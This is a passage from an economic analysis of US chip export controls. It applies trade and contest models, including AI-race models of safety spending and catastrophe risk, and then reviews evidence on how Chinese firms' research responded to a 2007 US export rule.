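### How much of the theory survives

The worked example can also be applied to firms that share only part of their market. Suppose an export control makes chips more expensive and raises the restricted firm's unit cost from $4 to $5. The firms still compete on price in the shared part of the market, but in the rest each firm is the only seller to its customers.

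| Part of its market that each firm shares | Protected firm's research spending | Restricted firm's research spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | −12% |
| 20% | +1% | −13% |
| 50% | +3% | −15% |
| All | +7% | −18% |

When the two firms share no market, a control on one doesn't affect the other's research, so the quota models' results for the protected firm don't apply. The restricted firm still does less research, because its higher costs reduce its sales. A loose cap on its chips, set at the number it already buys, would affect neither firm, whereas in the price-setting model it leads the restricted firm to do more research.

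With partial overlap, the protected firm responds weakly. At 20% overlap, its research spending rises by 1%, far less than it might change for unrelated reasons, such as a new investor. Open weights could make the response even smaller, because they let the restricted party's models spread without using its chips.

In a fully shared market, the quota results apply again if each customer needs a fixed amount of compute. If research can reduce that amount, the restricted firm has the additional reason described above to reduce it, and may then spend more on efficiency under a chip cap than under an equivalent sales quota.

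The markets of American and Chinese labs seem to overlap partially. The strategic effects described in trade theory are probably small for these labs, and the direct effects of scarce compute matter more.

### Denying a competitor its inputs

Economists have also modelled restrictions on inputs directly. Their leading case is a firm that makes both an input and the finished product, and must decide whether to sell the input to a competitor. In the 1980s, Japanese firms controlled about 80% of the market for DRAM, a type of computer memory. *Vertical Foreclosure and International Trade Policy* (Spencer and Jones, 1991) describes how these firms restricted exports, which forced American computer makers to cut production and raise prices. Toshiba and NEC sold both memory and computers, so they gained in both markets. An American anti-dumping case had helped cause the restriction, but prices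 rose more than the case required.

In Spencer and Jones's model, one unit of the input makes one unit of the finished product. The integrated firm sets the input's price, and then both firms choose how much of the finished product to sell in the competitor's home country. A higher input price makes the competitor sell less and the integrated firm sell more, but total sales fall and customers pay more.

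If the competitor can't get the input elsewhere and the integrated firm can sell freely in the competitor's country, the firm does best to sell its competitor none of the input and keep the market to itself. A small tariff on the finished product gives the firm a reason to sell some input, because doing so avoids the tariff. Suppose the price of the finished product is 100 minus total sales, and each unit of input costs 10 to make. Without a tariff, the firm sells no input. With a tariff of 10 per unit, it sells its competitor 4 units. If the country bars the firm's finished product, it sells 22.5 units, because it no longer has sales of its own there to protect.

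China's market for AI services is largely closed to American labs, so the United States is close to the last case. On commercial grounds alone, selling chips to China is then the better choice in the model. A government that still withholds them must be concerned about competition in third countries or about security, which Spencer and Jones didn't model. Nvidia would want to sell in any case, because it doesn't own a leading AI lab. Google, which designs chips and trains models, is closer to the integrated firm in their model.

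The decision also depends on the competitor's own supply. If the competitor can make a fixed amount of the input whatever the price, it will pay less for imports, and the integrated firm has more reason to cut it off. If the competitor's production responds strongly to price, cheap imports mostly displace that production instead of adding to its sales, so the integrated firm has more reason to supply it. In this model, the policies Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang favor follow from their assumptions about Huawei's production. Amodei argues that China will build its chip industry regardless, which in effect describes fixed supply. Huang's argument that sales keep China dependent requires supply that responds to price.

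Spencer and Jones left out research, but the protected firm's research should rise with its sales when the firms share a market, as in the last row of the table above.

### A race with one prize

Suppose instead that labs care only about being first, for example to build a system that can do AI research by itself. Economists model such races as contests, the classic example being patent races, in which parties spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and sell nothing to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to AI labs and leaves income from customers out of their final payoff to isolate the incentive to go faster.

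The simplest contest follows a formula by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total compute. If the prize is worth V, lab 1 buys x₁ units at a cost of c₁ each, and lab 2 buys x₂ units at c₂ each, then lab 1's expected payoff is

V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁.

Lab 1 buys compute until the last unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, and lab 2 does the same:

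V × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂ makes their left sides identical, so c₁x₁ = c₂x₂. Both labs therefore spend the same amount, however different their costs:

V × c₁c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)².

The table shows this for a prize of 100. In the two cap rows, the price of compute stays at 1 per unit, but the restricted lab can buy at most K units. The protected lab then buys √(100K) − K units.

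| | Spending, restricted / protected | Compute, restricted / protected | Expected payoff, restricted / protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay 1 per unit | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Restricted lab pays 2 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 11.1 / 22.2 | 11.1 / 44.4 |
| Restricted lab pays 4 | 16 / 16 | 4 / 16 | 4 / 64 |
| Both pay 2 | 25 / 25 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 25 / 25 |
| Restricted lab capped at 16 units | 16 / 24 | 16 / 24 | 24 / 36 |
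| Restricted lab capped at 4 units | 4 / 16 | 4 / 16 | 16 / 64 |

When compute becomes more expensive for the restricted lab, both labs spend less. The restricted lab gets less for its money, and the protected lab is now so likely to win that more compute adds little to its chances. In the trade example with full overlap, the protected firm's research rose because it gained customers. Here the protected lab can't gain customers, so only the weaker competition affects its spending.

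If the restricted side retaliates and the other lab's compute cost also rises to 2, each lab again spends 25 but now gets only 12.5 units of compute. Their chances of winning are equal again and, in this model, neither is worse off than before the first control, because the prize doesn't shrink if it takes longer to win. Restrictions in both directions can therefore slow AI development without changing research budgets.

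A cap harms the restricted lab less than a price rise that limits it to the same amount of compute. With four units, the lab's payoff is 16 under a cap but only 4 if it pays 4 per unit, because the higher price adds 12 to its spending. At the margin, the two policies are equivalent. A lab capped at four units would pay up to 4 per unit for slightly more compute, which is four times the official price, so smugglers and owners of foreign data centres can charge up to that much.

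Unlike the Tullock formula, Gan's model includes time, and it implies that a cut in compute delays a lab by less than one might expect. In his calibration, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. A lab that halves its research compute takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. His equation multiplies the share of compute used for research by the total stock, so a control that halved the stock would cause the same delay if the stock kept growing at the old rate. A control that cut the stock to a quarter would lengthen the period to 26.6 months. Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario and assumes the growth rates, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

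Whether a few months matter depends on the size of the prize. In the Tullock contest, halving the prize, V, halves all spending. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose training budget keeps growing exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, though both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. If customers value something with an upper limit, such as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, the gap eventually closes. If they value something without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap usually persists. The prize is small in the first case because others soon catch up with the winner. In the second, an early lead may last, so racing for it makes more sense.

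### Races with more than two labs

Several American labs compete with one another as well as with Chinese labs, and this can reverse the result for the protected side. In a Tullock contest with n labs, they buy a total amount of compute X = V(n − 1) / (sum of their unit costs). A lab with unit cost c buys X(1 − cX/V), or nothing if that is negative.

Suppose two American labs and one Chinese lab compete for a prize of 100. When all three pay 1 per unit, each spends 22.2. If the Chinese lab must pay 1.5, its spending falls to 12.2, while each American lab's rises to 24.5. At a price of 2, the Chinese lab drops out and the American labs spend 25 each. Each American lab then has a larger chance of winning, but still faces an equal American competitor.

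Which version applies depends on what the labs want. If OpenAI would mind losing to Anthropic as much as losing to DeepSeek, export controls on China give it no reason to relax. The two-lab result fits better if the American labs act as a single competitor, for instance because a government coordinates them or because they care only about which country wins.

The Tullock formula also gives the weaker lab a substantial chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the lab with more compute always wins, and neither lab recovers what it spent. With two labs and a prize of 100, each lab spends 50 on average when both pay 1 per unit of compute. If a control raises one lab's price to 2, average spending falls to 25 each. This is a 50% cut, compared with 11% for the same control in the Tullock contest. A control should therefore reduce both labs' spending more when compute decides the race more reliably.

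Limits on both labs can instead increase their total spending. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, used an all-pay auction to show that a spending cap for everyone can have this effect because it prevents the stronger bidder from pricing out the weaker one. In the AI example, if each lab may buy at most 24 units, and one still pays 2 per unit while the other pays 1, both buy the full 24. The restricted lab's spending rises from 25 to 48, and the protected lab's falls from 25 to 24. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, retaliation at most returned spending to its old level.

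Tullock's formula makes success depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, but Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that it might depend on the difference instead. In that case, an extra unit of compute changes the odds by the same amount whichever lab buys it. If the labs pay different prices, the last unit can't be just worth its cost to both, so in any steady equilibrium the lab with more expensive compute buys none. In this version, a lab that spends nothing still has some chance of winning. The formula's prediction that both sides always spend the same amount therefore depends on the assumption that the ratio determines success.

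It also fails if the sides value the prize differently, a case that Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines alongside differences in strength. A control might persuade the Chinese government that leadership in AI is more important than it had thought. If that doubles the value of the prize to the restricted side, from 100 to 200, while the control doubles the price of its compute, the restricted side buys 25 units, as many as before the control. It then spends 50 instead of 25, while the protected side still spends 25.

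A race for AI may also have several prizes, such as leadership in coding and in drug discovery. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies contests made up of several Tullock battles between players with different costs. If each battle had its own prize, the simple formula would apply to each one separately. When the reward depends on the combination of battles a lab wins, effort in one battle can affect the value of effort in another.

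### What a substitute is worth

Instead of accepting the higher price, the restricted lab could pay to avoid it, for example by helping a domestic supplier develop a chip. In the two-lab contest, doubling the lab's compute costs reduces its expected payoff from 25 to 11.1, so it would pay up to 13.9 for a substitute that restores the old cost. If the substitute costs 10, the lab would again spend 25 to buy 25 units of compute. Its total spending would be 35, which is 40% more than before the control, and its payoff would be 15.

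The restricted lab can therefore spend more in total even though the race gives it less reason to buy compute. The increase reflects how much the control has cost the lab and doesn't mean it has moved ahead. A tighter control also makes a substitute more valuable to the lab, which would pay up to 21 for one if its costs quadrupled.

The restricted lab gains more from the substitute if the protected lab doesn't know about it and keeps buying 22.2 units. The gain is then 16.8 instead of 13.9.

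Better algorithms can also be a substitute, since a method that halves the compute needed for a result has the same effect as halving the price of compute. But the restricted lab gains only if it keeps the method to itself. If it publishes the method and the protected lab adopts it, both labs' costs halve, so their relative costs stay the same, and so do their spending and chances of winning. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once, and finds that no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Chinese labs that publish efficient methods and open models must therefore have reasons other than winning this kind of race, such as attracting customers or developers.

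A government that imposes an export control can anticipate that the targeted country will respond with a substitute. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other observes the move and responds. The 2024 article *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* treats the American chip controls this way, with the United States choosing how strict to make them on a continuous scale. It emphasises the difficult trade-offs that the controls force on China.

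Strict controls might backfire in such a game if the restricted lab can build a substitute. Suppose the substitute costs 15. If the control doubles the restricted lab's compute costs, the lab loses 13.9, so it does not build the substitute, and the protected lab's payoff is 44.4. If the control quadruples the costs, the loss would be 21, so the restricted lab builds the substitute and competes on equal terms. The protected lab's payoff then falls to 25, the same as without a control. The protected lab does best when the control raises the restricted lab's compute costs to just under 2.16 times their old level, the point at which the substitute becomes worth building. A real government would have to guess where that point lies, and it may have security reasons to go beyond it.

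*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that restricting Chinese access to AI chips strengthens the economic incentive to build a supply chain free of American technology. Building one would be extremely difficult, but if the effort succeeded, the United States would lose much of its ability to govern AI through chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's actual response as an all-out effort to develop its own chips and end its dependence on foreign ones.

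Sometimes a buyer can change a supplier's terms just by threatening to build a substitute. In Rodrik and Yoon's *Strategic Trade Policy When Domestic Firms Compete Against Vertically Integrated Rivals*, a version of which appeared in 1995, a firm can develop an input itself or buy it from a foreign competitor. The competitor chooses to supply the input as long as it can't monopolise the final market by withholding it. The buyer's government does best to offer a subsidy larger than the fixed cost of developing the input, and it never has to pay because the offer changes the terms on which the competitor sells. This threat works because the supplier wants profit, so it would have less effect on a government that withholds chips for security reasons.

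Building the substitute is also a race, and the builder usually starts behind. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models this race among foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries climb a technology ladder and rarely skip a step. Those behind learn from the leaders, and Miao estimates that they pay only 22% of the leader's unit research cost. Catching up is still slow, because prices for a new generation of chips drop quickly and most of the profit goes to whoever produces it first.

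Miao then simulates a condition in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chip factories. Companies that take the money may not expand production in certain countries, including China. In the simulation, leading foreign foundries can't build in mainland China, so Chinese foundries learn less from them and progress more slowly. But if a trade disruption stops imports, the Chinese foundries have the home market to themselves, and the prospect of those sales gives them a reason to invest. Miao estimates that China accounts for about 22% of world demand for advanced chips, so the reserved market could be large. The restriction may hold Chinese foundries back or help them catch up, depending on how well it prevents learning and how likely a disruption is.

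The simple contest leaves out this history because every lab starts at the same level and only current costs matter. Miao follows a 2001 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which a firm's reason to innovate depends on its position relative to its competitors. Two firms at the same level have a strong reason to invest, because the one that gets a step ahead escapes close competition. A firm with a long lead gains less from another step, and a firm far behind may need many steps before it earns anything. Miao accordingly finds that subsidies help firms that are already competitive much more than firms that lag far behind. A substitute calculated to be worth 13.9 to a lab may therefore remain out of reach if the domestic chipmaker is several generations behind.

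## Safety spending in models of an AI race

The race models described so far leave out the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. If AI development can end in disaster, each developer also has to decide how much compute to use on preventing one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects that decision, so it is the most relevant of these models to export controls.

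### Dividing compute between performance and safety

Each developer in the model buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. If x is the compute used for performance and z the compute used for safety, performance p and safety s are

p = B × x^β and s = A × z^α × p^(−θ).

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponent α is the percentage by which safety improves when the developer uses 1% more compute for it, and β is the same for performance. The exponent θ measures the safety-performance tradeoff, or how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. It is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. If customers only buy systems that are both safe and capable, as they might with self-driving cars, θ could be close to zero or even negative.

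The variable s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. If s is 19, the odds are 19 to 1, which is a 5% chance of disaster. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster. A disaster harms every developer, including those that lost.

The paper's first claim is about identical developers that all pay the same price. A higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer multiplies all its compute by c. Its safety compute then raises s by a factor of c^α, while its extra performance changes s by a factor of c^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by

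c^(α − θβ).

If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles performance, and the dividing line is θ = 1. Halving all compute multiplies s by 1.41 when θ is 2, and by 0.84 when θ is 0.5. For a developer that starts with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance drops to 3.6% when θ is 2 and rises to 5.9% when θ is 0.5. It drops when θ is 2 because the system is less capable and so easier to make safe, which outweighs the loss of safety compute.

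Restrictions in both directions come closest to fitting this claim, because they make compute more expensive for everyone. Whether they increase safety depends on θ, which the paper does not estimate. Many experiments support the assumption that performance grows as a power of compute, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales. They cite two studies from 2021 and 2022 that found similar patterns on some safety benchmarks. Those studies provide little evidence about whether the next, more capable system will be harder to control.

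The claims also rest on computed examples, not proofs. The model has no simple formula for its equilibrium, so the paper solves it by computer for many combinations of values and reports the patterns that held in all of them.

### When only one developer pays more

An export control raises the price of compute for one side, whereas the paper studies subsidies, which lower it for one side. It also claims that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, provided that the developers lose something in a disaster. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

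Unless θ is low, however, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the subsidised developer builds a more capable system while its competitor is still close enough to be a threat.

Raising a competitor's price gives developers the same relative advantage as a subsidy but leaves overall prices higher. If a control doubles the price that Chinese developers pay, American developers pay half as much as their competitors, just as they would if a subsidy halved their own price. But the control has the same effect as halving the American price and then doubling both prices. The first step is the paper's subsidy, and the second is the general price rise in its first claim, so a control and a subsidy can have opposite effects on safety.

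The following example applies the model to two developers, with α and β both set to 0.5. It assumes that each developer starts with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that if either does, each loses as much as the prize is worth. These are convenient numbers rather than estimates.

| Price of compute | Chance of a disaster, weak tradeoff (θ = 0.5) | Chance of a disaster, strong tradeoff (θ = 2) |
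|---|---|---|
| Both developers pay 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Both pay 2 | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Restricted developer pays 2, protected developer pays 1 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Restricted developer pays 1, protected developer pays ½ | 9.2% | 10.1% |

When the tradeoff is weak, the subsidy makes a disaster less likely and the control makes it more likely, but both effects reverse when the tradeoff is strong. A finding that a moderate subsidy to the leader is good or bad for safety therefore does not automatically apply to a control on its competitor.

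The two developers also respond differently to the control.

| Change when the restricted developer's price doubles | Protected, θ = 0.5 | Restricted, θ = 0.5 | Protected, θ = 2 | Restricted, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on safety | +3% | +6% | +1% | −13% |
| Compute used for safety | +3% | −47% | +1% | −57% |
| Compute used for performance | −5% | −53% | −3% | −41% |
| Chance of causing a disaster (5% before) | 4.9% | 5.7% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

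When the tradeoff is weak, the restricted developer spends more on safety but still becomes more dangerous, because that money buys much less compute. When the tradeoff is strong, it cuts its safety budget but becomes less dangerous, because its system is much less capable. A change in a restricted developer's safety budget therefore doesn't show whether its systems have become safer.

The protected developer barely changes its behavior. The control raises its chance of winning from 50% to between 56% and 59%, so it faces nearly as much pressure as before.

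A tighter control would relieve more of the pressure, but it wouldn't give the protected developer the cheap compute that helps make a subsidised developer safe. The claim about large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed size, and Jensen and colleagues note that the claim no longer strictly holds if developers value performance for its own sake. This is a serious limitation for AI labs because their customers pay more for better models, which gives even a lab with no close competitor a reason to improve its models. The model also doesn't allow developers to leave the race, which a severe control might make them do.

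### Productive developers and cautious ones

Two further claims compare a subsidy for one developer with the same subsidy for its competitor. These comparisons apply more easily to export controls, because the overall price level is the same whichever developer is restricted, and only the choice of developer matters.

The third claim assumes that one developer gets more performance out of the same compute. If either developer can cause a disaster and the tradeoff is weak, subsidising the less productive one is better for safety, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the developer that is behind to neglect it. If the tradeoff is strong enough, subsidising the more productive developer is better, because a wider gap takes pressure off the likely winner. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better for any θ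 above −1.

For export controls, a strong tradeoff implies that restricting the less productive developer is safer than restricting the more productive one. That would support controls on China if American labs were more productive, but restricting neither may be safer still. In the paper's example with a very strong tradeoff, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody.

The fourth claim is about two developers, one of which thinks safety takes little work while the other thinks it takes a lot. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidizing the cautious developer is safer than giving the same subsidy to its competitor. If the disagreement is small, subsidizing the competitor can be safer.

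Caution can also mean that a developer would suffer more from a disaster. In that case, it is often safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, because it will sacrifice safety if it is losing, while the more cautious one won't sacrifice much even then. A lead removes the less cautious developer's reason to cut safety, so a control that holds it back can make it more dangerous. A government that believes its own labs are somewhat more careful than foreign ones can't conclude from this model that holding back the foreign labs will increase safety.

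### How large a lead makes developers cautious

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which began much of this literature, models a race in which the size of the lead is decisive. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

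Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is also s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain 0.6. A lead at least as large as the enmity level allows full safety.

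An export control that holds back the follower widens the lead, Δ, which makes the leader safer in this model. But the control might also make the two sides more hostile. If it widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to about 0.53. A control on the leader narrows the lead, which makes the leader less safe. If restrictions in both directions leave the lead unchanged, they affect safety only through enmity.

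Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, largely reverses this finding. According to Jensen and colleagues, who cite an earlier draft, the paper found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the rivalry is intense and cutting corners practically guarantees victory. That exception resembles the 2016 model, in which the team with the higher score always wins.

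Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also treat the capability gap as important in their study of races in which a side can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. In related work, Stafford and Trager found that a leader may want to share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race, as long as the two aren't too close in capability. An export control could widen the gap enough to make such a deal attractive to the leader, but the leader would have to offer something that the control was meant to withhold.

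None of this implies that a lead makes the follower more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Unlike the 2016 model, this one allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing to the other side.

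The model's formulas can show what happens when an export control widens one state's lead. Suppose the loser gets nothing and a catastrophe is as bad for each state as winning is good. With moderate technological uncertainty (0.2 in the model), two equal states each prefer to pause if the other pauses, but to race if the other races. The risk of catastrophe may therefore be zero or 15%, depending on whether they trust each other.

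Suppose a control gives one state a 73% chance of winning when both pause. That state prefers to pause whatever its competitor does. The laggard prefers to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%. The chance of a catastrophe is then 15% of 44%, or 6.6%. The control therefore lowers the risk if both states were racing before, but raises it if both were pausing.

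This result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. With the same lead, the laggard also pauses if it expects the harm from a catastrophe to be at least 1.57 times the value of winning. If the harm is less than 0.70 times that value, both states race.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants' choices also depended on their opponent's earlier choices. People in a simplified game have much less at stake than a government or a company, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

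### What a leader would choose

A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but the developer may prefer to spend that time on something else. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. After stopping, a firm keeps earning from the technology it already has.

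A firm without a serious competitor keeps developing AI as long as the growth in its profits exceeds the added risk. For example, it continues if another month of development would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster. In the model, two competing firms never stop earlier than this monopolist would. Even an export control that eliminated the competition would therefore leave the risk that a monopolist accepts for profit. That risk may be far higher than the public would accept, because the firm counts only its own losses.

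The result requires that a competitor's progress never reduce the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. When that holds, weakening a competitor can only reduce the protected firm's incentive to continue. The result might not hold if customers lost interest in any improvement once a competitor had caught up.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose only how fast to develop AI, not how much to spend on safety, and they can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed and that danger arises only when the most capable firm gets ahead of it.

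If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which the leader can wait for safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Even when the firms expect restraint, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may pause to let the follower catch up, or keep going to preserve its lead.

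In one example from the middle range, the leader starts slightly ahead of the follower and level with safety knowledge. If it expects both firms to hold back once they are level with each other, it slows down. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races immediately, because that brings a payoff of 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 from slowing down. Slowing down is slightly worse in this case because the leader would give up its advantage for only a temporary period of safety.

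The leader's capabilities can also be so far ahead of safety knowledge that waiting isn't worthwhile, because it would have to forgo growth for a long time while its existing systems remained dangerous. An export control that makes the follower's capabilities less visible could make restraint even harder. In a version of the model where each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its competitor responds.

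Gan's model of racing labs offers another reason why a protected lab might not slow down. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the danger. In his calibration, three competing labs devote half their compute to capability research, which leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two labs, the share of compute devoted to capability research drops to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%.

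Pushing one of three labs out of a race could therefore reduce the risk considerably. But Gan's calculation assumes that, at a given speed, two labs together are as dangerous as three. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, going from three labs to two reduces the remaining labs' incentive to race by only about a tenth. The labs in his model also all belong to one country, so the numbers may not apply to a foreign competitor. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) reach the related conclusion that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

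More safety research can also lead labs to speed up capability research. If the labs in Gan's model learned 25% more from each month of safety work and kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of their compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. A protected lab that uses its lead for safety research may likewise speed up and lose part of the safety benefit.

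### How much time a control buys

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the time that a lead provides. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

Gan's example starts with a follower that trails by six months and owes 81% of its progress at that point to diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The last part takes longest because there is little left to copy and the follower must rely on its own research. With a constant research speed a, an initial gap G and a monthly diffusion rate δ, the catch-up time is

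ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a published scenario and fitted the diffusion rate to them. The 81% therefore follows from that scenario and does not measure how much Chinese labs learn from American ones.

A control on chips mainly slows the follower's own research. Slowing that research by 25% requires a 44% cut in research compute and lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the diffusion rate, for instance by better protecting algorithms, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

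Gan also calculates how much the leader could use the extra time to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which is 80% when both sides race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29%. Slowing the follower's research by 25% lowers it to 28% with the same pause, and to 24% with a pause that lasts the full 13.5 months. Nearly all the benefit comes from the pause, and the control mostly allows a slightly longer one.

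A leader might well decline to pause. In the payoffs that Gan assumes for governments, a country that waits while its competitor advances gets 0.6, compared with 1.0 if both race. Without an agreement, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. A leader that fears being overtaken would therefore try to keep the extra lead time it gained from a control. The payoffs are assumptions, but they reflect the fear that governments give as a reason for controls.

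The calculations also assume that the danger from the follower ends once the leader finishes. If the follower goes on to finish too, the chance of a catastrophe is 94% even after the leader's 12-month pause, largely because the follower learns about safety at only half the leader's full-speed rate. The chance would be 62% if the follower learned at that full rate, and 47% if it kept its own slower research but also adopted half of the leader's safety findings.

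The restricted party's safety work therefore matters more in this version than the few weeks a control adds. Gan sets the follower's safety research in advance, so his model can't predict whether scarce compute would lead it to do less. The model does suggest a drawback to cutting diffusion. Measures that keep capability methods from the follower may also keep safety findings from it, especially if they discourage researchers from publishing or working together. Leaders could avoid some of this loss by publishing safety findings separately, although safety and capability work overlap.

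A control could also affect whether the two sides can agree to pause together. In Gan's main example, each country monitors the other to deter it from secretly resuming development. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in only 5.7 months two years later. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth.

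Limiting the follower's compute gives the leader more time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader that was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But export controls may make the follower less willing to agree. If the leader could expect a race to give it 55% instead of 50% of the control over the future, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile after 10.8 months.

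The agreement could last longer if it included safety research. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and the leader can verify it, cooperation becomes less dangerous and more valuable to both. In the main example, cooperation then remains worthwhile until month 25.5. The restricted country would need enough compute for that research, so export controls that left it too little could undermine this part of the agreement.

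## How Chinese firms' research responded to US export controls

A restricted firm could do less research because it loses inputs and sales, or more because it wants to replace what it can no longer buy. The United States restricted exports to Chinese firms well before it controlled AI chips, and economists have used those earlier controls to find out which effect was stronger. Most of the firms they studied were manufacturers.

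### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

In July 2006, BIS proposed controls on exporting 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses to China. After a public consultation, it dropped 18 and kept 59. Its reviewers looked first at how useful each product was to the military, then at how much of it American firms exported, and last at whether China could get it from other countries. Under the final rule of June 2007, an American exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that one of these products would be put to military use in China.

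*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the dropped products to form a comparison group. The treated firms had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The comparison firms had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the controlled ones. Both groups therefore bought specialised goods that BIS had initially wanted to control, and some of the dropped goods are very similar to controlled ones. For example, instruments for checking semiconductor wafers stayed on the list, while optical instruments for inspecting wafers were dropped.

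Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how much each group changed after 2007 and attribute the gap between the two changes to the rule. If patents rose by five per firm among importers of controlled products and by three among the others, the estimated effect would be two patents per firm. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. To make this assumption more plausible, Liu and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between firms, local events in each year, and possible existing differences in the trends of fast-growing or innovative firms. Their data cover about 10,400 manufacturers from 2000 to 2013.

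| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Effect on that share | Effect on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imports of them from other countries | 46% | −3.8 points | No clear change |
| Imports of them from all countries | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
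| Patents related to controlled products | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

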